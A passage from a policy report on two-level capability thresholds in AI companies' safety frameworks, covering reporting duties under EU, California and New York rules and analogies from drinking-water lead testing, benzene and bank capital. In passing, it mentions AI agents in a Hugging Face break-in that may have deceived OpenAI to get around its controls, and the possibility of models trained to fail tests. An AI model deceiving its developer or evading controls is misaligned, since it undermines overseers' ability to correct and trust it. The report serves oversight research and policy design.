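| Anthropic: staff survey | After tests stopped ruling out a breach | Avoided new duties | Yes | Discretion |
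| Anthropic: 2026 rewrite | No publicly known trigger for a pause | Looser | Extensive | Open weakening |
| OpenAI: 2025 revision | Before the first High model | Little change | Yes | Probably revision |
| OpenAI: 2026 rewrite | After Astra's results | Practice stricter, new thresholds unknown | General | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | After the model's results | Looser | Yes | Discretion |

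None of these cases proves gaming, which would require evidence that a company made the change to keep a breach from being recorded. xAI's case comes closest. In four of the others, the rules left the decision to the company, which could reach the convenient answer without breaking them. Company discretion is therefore the better-documented problem, and it also makes gaming hard to detect.

Google's version 3.0 and Anthropic's security standard are harder to judge because either an honest or a dishonest company could have published the same text on the same day. Dated internal drafts would help. For example, if Google began rewriting its CBRN levels before it tested Deep Think, the seven-week gap would mean very little.

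## Reporting duties and outside checks

Dated drafts and full test records would settle some of these disputes, but companies mostly decide who sees them. A lower trigger improves outside oversight only if someone outside the company learns of the breach in time to act and can check the company's account of it.

### What companies promise to tell governments

If a model reaches a CCL, the upper of Google's two levels, and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to give the appropriate authorities relevant information, such as test results and its plans for safeguards. This commitment doesn't cover a model that has reached only an alert threshold or a TCL. It also doesn't cover a model that has reached a CCL if Google judges that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, so a model could pass both levels without Google having promised to tell any government.

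In the 2024 version of its framework, quoted by Pistillo and Stix, Google wrote that it was exploring how to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met its evaluation thresholds. That wording seems to cover early warnings, which the current clause leaves out.

Google has been more open than its promise requires, publishing its cyber and CBRN alerts in technical reports and model cards. But it publishes those documents when it releases a model, so outsiders can't learn from them that an unreleased model has set off an alert.

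Other companies also left the timing open in their 2024 promises. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its existing standard, but set no deadline. OpenAI didn't commit to sharing results before release. It published the system card for GPT-4o 86 days after releasing the model, but published the card for its next major model, o1-preview, on the day of release.

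### The European Union's code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has much more detailed reporting duties. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin demanding information, access to models or recalls a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

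The Code's "trigger points" determine when a developer runs quick extra tests, for example after a certain amount of time or training computation, or when more people get access. Unlike lower triggers, they don't depend on what the model can do. They still help against gaming, because a schedule fixed in advance makes it harder to put off an unwelcome test.

The Code's risk tiers are closer to the two-level designs described earlier. For CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, a signatory must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a forecast of how long that will take. But the signatory decides where to set the tiers, and could leave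 out any that come early enough to serve as a warning.

When judging whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, safeguards that fail and capability gains after the test. The Code sets no minimum margin, although AISI's hacking tests suggest that an adequate allowance for weak elicitation alone could be large.

The developer explains its margin in a Model Report, which it must submit to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include every test result that matters for understanding the main risks, so a result at the warning level should appear in it. The developer also describes how it expects its more advanced models to differ. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

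These reports could still arrive late. Suppose a model crosses a lower trigger in training, four months before release. The developer can wait until release to report it. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the detailed results can follow up to 15 business days later, provided that an interim report explains why the risks are acceptable. If the developer had nine months between trigger and limit, more than half of that time could pass before the AI Office saw the results. If the company kept the model for its own use, there would be no market release to set the deadline. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expect companies to do this with models that can do AI research.

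The Code would also help with disputes over changed thresholds. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version of their framework within five business days of approving it, along with an explanation of how and why the framework changed. The public change log for Google's version 3.0, which gives only a date, would not meet this standard. However, the public may see only a summary of what the AI Office receives.

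### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. The thresholds "may" have several tiers, so a lower trigger is optional.

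By the time one of these large companies releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

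The duty to report on internal use comes closest to revealing a lower-level breach before release. It covers "any assessment", which seems to include one that finds the risk is still low. But the company writes the summary, and a biology alert about misuse by future customers might not belong in it. If a breach came just after one summary, the state might not learn of it for three months. Three months is more than two-fifths of the 208 days between OpenAI's High and Critical decisions in cyber.

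California also requires incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such reports come too late to warn of a capability, but they can show that a developer had placed a model at the wrong level.

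Employees may be a better source of early information. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation. They can report to the state attorney general or federal regulators. An employee on another team who noticed that the company had concealed a result might not be protected.

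An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this among the requirements removed to address opponents' concerns. Without audits, the state has to rely more on the companies' own summaries and on staff who report problems.

New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It therefore imposed no duties in any of the cases described so far.

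The table compares the rules with a proposal by Pistillo and Stix for much earlier reports.

| Rule or proposal | Who hears | When | Does a lower-level breach get reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Governments | When a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk; no deadline | No commitment |
| EU Code | AI Office | By market release, then in updates | Test results should show it, but possibly months later |
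| California's SB 53, releases | The public | By release | Only if the published summary mentions it |
| California's SB 53, internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Possibly, if the assessment covers it |
| Pistillo and Stix | AI safety institute | When internal tests first find it | Yes |

### Reporting the first signs

Pistillo and Stix propose that developers report precursor capabilities to government AI safety institutes before release. They support this by pointing out that other regulated industries already share performance figures before going to market. In the United States, for example, an applicant for a nuclear plant licence has to state the reactor's proposed maximum power.

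Pistillo and Stix favour safety institutes because these have technical staff, don't compete with developers and mostly lack regulatory powers. A developer has less to fear from telling a body that can't fine it, but such a body also can't order more tests or stop a training run. It would have to persuade the developer or tell a regulator, and a developer that expected it to tell a regulator might be as guarded with the institute as with the regulator. The EU AI Office combines both roles, so Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between the staff who receive early warnings and those who enforce the law.

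Early reports could also leak. Hostile groups might learn which capabilities were within reach, and rivals might cut corners to catch up. Pistillo and Stix note that some researchers have therefore suggested holding back detailed results until release. They instead propose increasing secrecy as a capability gets closer to the red line. An institute could handle reports of early reasoning skills with ordinary confidentiality, then mark later ones as controlled or classify them. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know would see the most sensitive reports.

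Institutes in different countries would also alert one another, if necessary sharing only the part of a report the others needed to act. The UK institute had already shared its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its US counterpart.

These precautions are a reasonable response to the risk of leaks, since governments already exchange nuclear and intelligence information in similar ways. But they would keep most independent researchers from checking whether a developer or an institute had interpreted a result correctly. California has accepted a milder form of this trade-off. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but officials can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

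### Keeping developers willing to test

Mandatory reporting could discourage testing, because a developer that doesn't run a test has no result to report. California's duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal risk has this weakness. The duty to follow a published framework reduces this weakness, but each developer writes its own.

The European Commission's Code deals with the problem more directly by requiring tests as well as a report. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and describe how they tried to bring out the model's abilities. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. An evaluator reading those samples might notice that the model ran out of tokens or lacked an obvious tool, which a low score alone wouldn't show.

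Another option is to protect developers that report promptly. Pistillo and Stix suggest several precedents:

- EU money-laundering law protects firms and their staff from liability when they disclose information in good faith.
- EU competition authorities give full immunity from fines to the first company that supplies enough evidence of a cartel.
- The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the part of a penalty based on the gravity of a violation if a company discloses the violation voluntarily.

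The cartel example is the weakest fit. Cartel members confess partly because they fear another member will confess first, but a developer hiding a test result has no partner company to fear. The environmental policy is closer because it covers a single company that finds a problem in its own operations.

Leniency removes a fine but not the cost of the safeguards that follow an honest report. It would therefore help most with developers that missed or hid an earlier breach and might otherwise stay silent to avoid punishment. To preserve the incentive to report early, a regulator would have to limit leniency to developers that reported the breach before anyone else found it.

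California's law has a narrower protection. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption protects an honest developer from punishment when a test turns out to have been wrong, but it also makes it harder to punish a developer for a weak test that it can plausibly defend.

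### Evaluators who depend on access

Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release, so they have a reason to avoid offending the developer. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A developer that doesn't use such an evaluator before release must justify this in its Model Report.

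After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where available. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

This protection is unusually strong, but the developer still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. The developer also doesn't have to provide this access for a model it considers at least as safe as one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This gives a developer that wants to keep evaluators out another reason to prefer low scores.

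Thorough outside checks also cost money and require scarce expertise. The experts who led the Code's drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, or about 7 to 20 for each company. They also warned that the Act's compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, which would leave far fewer staff for each model. California limits the burden by reserving its most demanding duties for large companies, and the Code lets smaller ones file less detailed reports.

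Outside evaluators embedded in an AI company could learn of a breach while a model is still in training. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to host such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

How much this improves oversight depends on what the evaluators can see and whom they can tell. METR, for example, saw evidence in Anthropic's internal data that Anthropic then kept out of the public report. An embedded evaluator would be more useful to a regulator if it could report a breach without the company's consent. Both pledges are voluntary, so the companies could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

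Evaluators can reduce one kind of dependence on developers by keeping their tests private, as METR already does with some of its tasks. A developer can't train a model to fail or refuse specific questions the developer has never seen, and it can't choose the easiest version of a test somebody else runs. When testing for a dangerous capability, the evaluator would also need to confirm that it had received the strongest version of the model, with the tools and computing time a capable attacker would use.

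## Two-level limits in drinking water, workplaces and banks

Much like AI developers, American water utilities run their own tests, report their own results and take on expensive duties if a result is too high. They have done this for lead since 1991. US workplace and bank regulators have also spent decades using a lower level to prompt action before an upper one is reached.

### The lead trigger that never took effect

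Lead gets into drinking water mainly from old pipes and household plumbing, especially the service lines that connect buildings to the water main. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set an action level of 15 micrograms per litre. Utilities test taps in homes likely to have high readings, and a utility exceeds the action level if more than 10% of its samples are above this concentration. It must then take steps such as treating the water so that it corrodes pipes less, informing the public and replacing lead pipes. It breaks the rule only if it fails to take these steps.

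EPA's health goal for lead is zero, so the action level doesn't mark a safe amount. EPA (2021) explains that it chose 15 parts per billion after examining data from 39 medium-sized water systems, as a level that generally represented effective corrosion treatment. In 1991 it had acknowledged that it had no precise statistical analysis to support the number.

In January 2021, EPA added a trigger level of 10, partly at the suggestion of an association of state regulators. The new level lay between the action level and 5, the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably measure. The main duties at each level were as follows:

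| Type of water system | Above 10, up to 15 | Above 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Already treats its water for corrosion | Improve the treatment | Improve the treatment, after more thorough tests if it has lead pipes |
| Doesn't treat its water for corrosion | Study the options and get state approval for one | Install treatment, even if later readings fall |
| Medium or large, with lead pipes | Replace pipes towards a goal set in consultation with the state | Replace 3% of the pipes a year |
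| Small | Choose what it would do above 15 | Carry out its choice |

The trigger was meant to give utilities time to prepare. EPA accepted that waiting for the results of a corrosion study could delay improvements by up to two years. A utility that did its study after passing 10 could therefore install treatment much sooner if it later passed 15. The same reasoning supports having AI developers start on safeguards at a lower trigger.

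Some people wanted the trigger at 5, or even 1. EPA refused because many more utilities would then have needed state officials to review their plans, and it didn't think the states could handle the extra work. A very low AI trigger would have the same problem if every breach required attention from the few people qualified to evaluate frontier models.

Others objected to having a trigger at all, arguing that the public would mistake it for a health limit and that EPA could avoid the extra complexity by lowering the action level instead. EPA replied that other drinking-water rules also increase the required action in steps. Betanzo, an outside expert quoted in Circle of Blue's *EPA Revises Rules for Lead in Drinking Water*, worried that the complexity of the whole rule would outweigh its benefits.

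The critics largely won. In December 2021, EPA (2021) announced that it would revise the rule and look for ways to simplify it. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024) removed the trigger and lowered the action level to 10. EPA made these changes to simplify the rule and to get utilities to start treating water and warning the public sooner.

It had also concluded from over 30 years of experience that tap tests were a poor basis for deciding whether to replace lead pipes, because the pipes can release lead even when a utility's test results are below the action level. With limited exceptions, utilities now have to replace all the lead pipes they control within ten years of the date the rule starts to apply, whatever their test results.

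No utility seems ever to have had to act on the trigger, so nobody can tell how well it would have worked. Utilities would have had to comply with the 2021 rule from October 2024, but the 2024 rule requires them to follow most of the pre-2021 requirements until the new ones apply in late 2027. That date may also change, based on how the consultancy CDM Smith interprets statements from EPA's leadership.

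The change to the pipe replacement rule may be more useful to AI regulators than the brief history of the trigger. A utility can no longer avoid replacing pipes by getting a low reading, so it has less reason to want one. An AI regulator could require some safeguards, such as strong protection against theft of model weights, for every frontier model regardless of its test scores. That would be harder to justify than requiring utilities to replace lead pipes, because no amount of lead is known to be safe, whereas many AI models below a trigger are probably harmless.

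### How utilities got lower readings

The best-known case is Flint, Michigan. The city changed its water source in April 2014 and didn't add corrosion inhibitors to the new supply. It later submitted 71 samples that put it above the action level. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the state told the city to drop two samples for violating the testing guidelines, and that the remaining 69 put it below the level.

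More than 10% of a city's samples are above 15 if there are at least eight high readings out of 71, or at least seven out of 69. Dropping two samples could therefore change the outcome only if Flint had exactly eight high readings and both dropped samples were among them.

The state may have had valid reasons for excluding those two, but checking only the high readings for mistakes tends to lower the result, even if every exclusion is correct. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weakness. In Flint, outside testing showed how misleading the official result was. Pieper, Martin and colleagues organised sampling by residents across the city and found that the 90th percentile, the figure EPA compares with the action level, was 26.8.

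Flint had also told residents to run the cold tap for five minutes, then let the water sit for six hours before taking a sample. EPA warns that this practice, called pre-flushing, can make lead levels look significantly lower than they are. Prosecutors alleged in 2016 that Michigan officials had improperly manipulated the samples by giving this instruction. An EPA official had said the previous autumn that pre-flushing wasn't a best practice but wasn't illegal, according to Michigan Public (2016).

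Utilities elsewhere also used pre-flushing, not necessarily to hide anything. Water Online's *Faulty Tests Downplay Lead Levels At Top Utilities* reports that the head of the water division in Columbus, Ohio, said the state's environmental agency had recommended it. A low reading alone isn't enough to tell why the tester chose the method, and the same is true of weak elicitation in AI tests.

Lead levels rose in Washington, DC, after the utility changed its disinfectant, but because high samples were invalidated in 2001, nobody detected and reported the rise until almost a year later, according to *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines*.

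Outside tests sometimes found far more lead than official ones. *Out of Plumb* describes a 1993 *Consumer Reports* survey in which 17% of samples from Chicago were over the limit, compared with 3% in the official tests a year earlier. The magazine's readers collected the samples, and those who suspected a problem may have been more likely to take part. The gap is a reason to examine the official method, but it doesn't prove that Chicago manipulated anything.

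*Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* (Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) provides the best statistical evidence. Utilities commonly round their lead readings, and honest rounding can produce clusters that look like deliberate bunching at a cut-off. The paper presents a method for distinguishing the two.

It applies the method to reports from 2011 to 2020. The rule already had two levels in practice, because a utility with a reading above 5 had to keep testing frequently and one above 15 had to take costly corrective steps. Before the Flint emergency of 2016, about 3% of medium-sized systems and 0.5% of small ones reported a value exactly at the federal threshold, the highest reading that does not exceed it. Among small systems, most of the suspicious reports came from Alabama. After Flint, the clusters almost disappeared, according to UMass Amherst's *Questionable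 Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*.

The thresholds were the same before and after Flint, so the change probably came from closer scrutiny and new EPA guidance against questionable sampling. That supports the idea that developers will report more honestly if they think someone may check. The study doesn't allege deliberate fraud. Its percentages also don't estimate all gaming, because a utility that pre-flushed its taps could have accurately reported a low reading well away from any cut-off.

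### How EPA changed the sampling rules

The 2021 rule banned instructions to flush taps, or to clean or remove their screens, before sampling. It also required wide-mouth bottles, according to a fact sheet from the Town of Carthage in Tennessee. In homes with a lead service line, utilities had to test the fifth litre from the tap. The first litre has mostly been sitting in the household plumbing, while the fifth is more likely to have been in the lead line.

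The 2024 rule requires utilities to test both litres from these homes and count whichever has more lead. EPA cites results from Michigan, where this method put more utilities above the action level than testing either litre alone did. Running an AI model with two harnesses and counting the higher score would work the same way.

EPA also made it harder for utilities to dilute their results with samples from homes at lower risk. Suppose a utility has to take 100 samples but has only 80 homes with lead pipes. It samples all 80, then another 30 homes without lead pipes, and 11 of the 110 results are above the action level. If all 110 counted, the share above the level would be exactly 10%, and the utility wouldn't have to act. Under the 2024 rule, it has to use the 100 highest results, so the share is 11% and it has to act.

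A water utility that takes fewer samples than required must still calculate a result from the ones it has, and that result can put it over the action level. But it can't use an incomplete set to show that it may stop treatment or test less often. EPA said it was concerned that some utilities might undersample on purpose. The same rule would suit AI evaluations. If a developer had to run 100 attempts and ran only ten, the result could still count as a breach but couldn't be used to clear the model.

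Before 2021, a utility required to replace 7% of its lead pipes a year could count a pipe as replaced without digging it up if a water sample from it had a lead level at or below 15 parts per billion. The 2021 rule lowered the annual rate to 3% but counted only full replacements.

Some commenters warned that utilities would cut back on voluntary testing if the results could count against them. EPA disagreed, and it counts customer-requested tests only if they meet the same standards as the official samples. EPA can risk a drop in voluntary testing because utilities must still take a minimum number of official samples. A reporting duty for AI companies would also need to require a minimum amount of testing.

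### Benzene in the workplace

Benzene is an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration limits workers' average exposure over an eight-hour day to 1 part per million and sets an action level at half that. Employers whose workers are at or above the action level have to measure exposure every year and offer medical examinations to those exposed often enough. Above the limit, they have to measure every six months and bring exposure down.

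The buffer mainly allows for day-to-day variation. Suppose daily exposure in a job is lognormal with a median of 0.5 ppm and a geometric standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of days fall between 0.25 and 1 ppm. Exposure would then exceed the 1 ppm limit on about 16% of days, but an inspector could easily visit on a day when it didn't. With a median of 0.3 ppm, exposure would exceed the limit on only about 4% of days. A reading of 0.5 ppm is therefore a good reason to keep measuring, even if exposure isn't rising.

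It is hard to tell how much the action level has protected workers. The agency introduced it in 1987, in the same rule that cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm, so either change could explain any later fall in exposure. The benzene rule is a good example of how to choose a buffer when measurements vary, but it is weak evidence that a lower trigger changes what employers do.

### Capital levels for banks

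A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose money. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of capital levels at which regulators have to step in. The table shows the levels for total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, one of several ratios that regulators use:

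| Category | Total capital ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to below 10% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 6% to below 8% | Must submit a plan to restore capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Tighter restrictions, which can include an order to raise capital |
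| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators normally take control within 90 days |

*The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law without taking on more credit risk to compensate. This suggests that known thresholds with firm consequences can change behaviour before anyone crosses them.

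The evidence that regulators intervened earlier is weaker. In *Will Legislated Early Intervention Prevent the Next Banking Crisis?* (1997), Peek and Rosengren looked back at the New England banking crisis and concluded that the new levels would have done little, because examiners had usually spotted troubled banks before their capital fell far enough to trigger them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Government Accountability Office reported in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) that the system hadn't prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Capital falls only after a bank recognises its losses, so the office recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers based on other signs of trouble.

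So a mandatory response doesn't help much if the measure that triggers it changes too late. An AI threshold based on a test that only very capable models can pass would have the same flaw, however strict the duties attached to it.

International rules agreed after 2008 added a "conservation buffer" that banks are supposed to use in bad times. Banks need core capital of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus 2.5% for the buffer. A bank may dip into the buffer, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses. Regulators encouraged banks to use their buffers to keep lending during the COVID-19 pandemic. Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2022), in *Caution: do not cross!*, found that euro-area banks with little capital to spare above their buffers lent less than other banks.

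These banks treated 7%, the lower level of concern, as if it were the minimum. An AI developer might treat a lower trigger the same way if crossing it would alarm investors or bring in outside testers. This would make its models safer only if the developer held back their dangerous abilities and not just their scores.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms have long faced extra duties once they reach 50 employees, including some on staff representation and profit-sharing. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that firms cluster just below 50 employees and that the number of firms drops sharply from 50 on. Some productive firms were evidently staying small to avoid the duties.

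The pile-up is much weaker in data from employers' social security declarations than in data from tax returns, so part of it may come from how firms count their staff. How strongly firms appear to respond to a cut-off can therefore depend on the data source. Comparing AI developers' test scores with reports from outside users could reveal similar discrepancies.

Since 2020, France has applied many of the duties only once a firm has stayed at or above the threshold for five years in a row, so a firm can now hire a fiftieth worker for a busy year without much risk. The same delay would defeat the purpose of an AI trigger, because a model could pass the upper limit while the developer waited to see whether the breach would last.

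### Units, data and speed

Regulators in these fields agree on what they are measuring. A microgram of lead is the same everywhere, and banks calculate capital under common accounting rules. Even so, utilities and regulators have argued for more than 30 years about which litre of water to test for lead. AI developers and regulators also have to agree on what counts as a unit of capability, and a single model's score can change by tens of points depending on the software around it.

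The older fields also have far more data. Andarge and colleagues could look for manipulation because about 50,000 water systems report to EPA, and the researchers had reports from before and after Flint. EPA estimates that the 2024 version of its rule will bring annual benefits of $13 billion to $25 billion at a cost of less than $2 billion. An AI regulator couldn't make a comparable estimate for a lower trigger, because nobody knows how likely a model just above it is to cause a disaster.

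Lead pipes also corrode slowly enough for regulators to correct their mistakes. EPA took 45 months to replace the 2021 rule with the 2024 one, and utilities kept following most of the older requirements in the meantime. Even at METR's slowest estimate of one doubling every seven months, the length of task that AI models can handle would grow more than eightyfold in that time. If a legislature wrote a specific test score into law, every new model might pass it before the law took effect. The legislature would do better to set the duties in law and let a technical body update the tests, provided the body published its reasons and the developers didn't control it.
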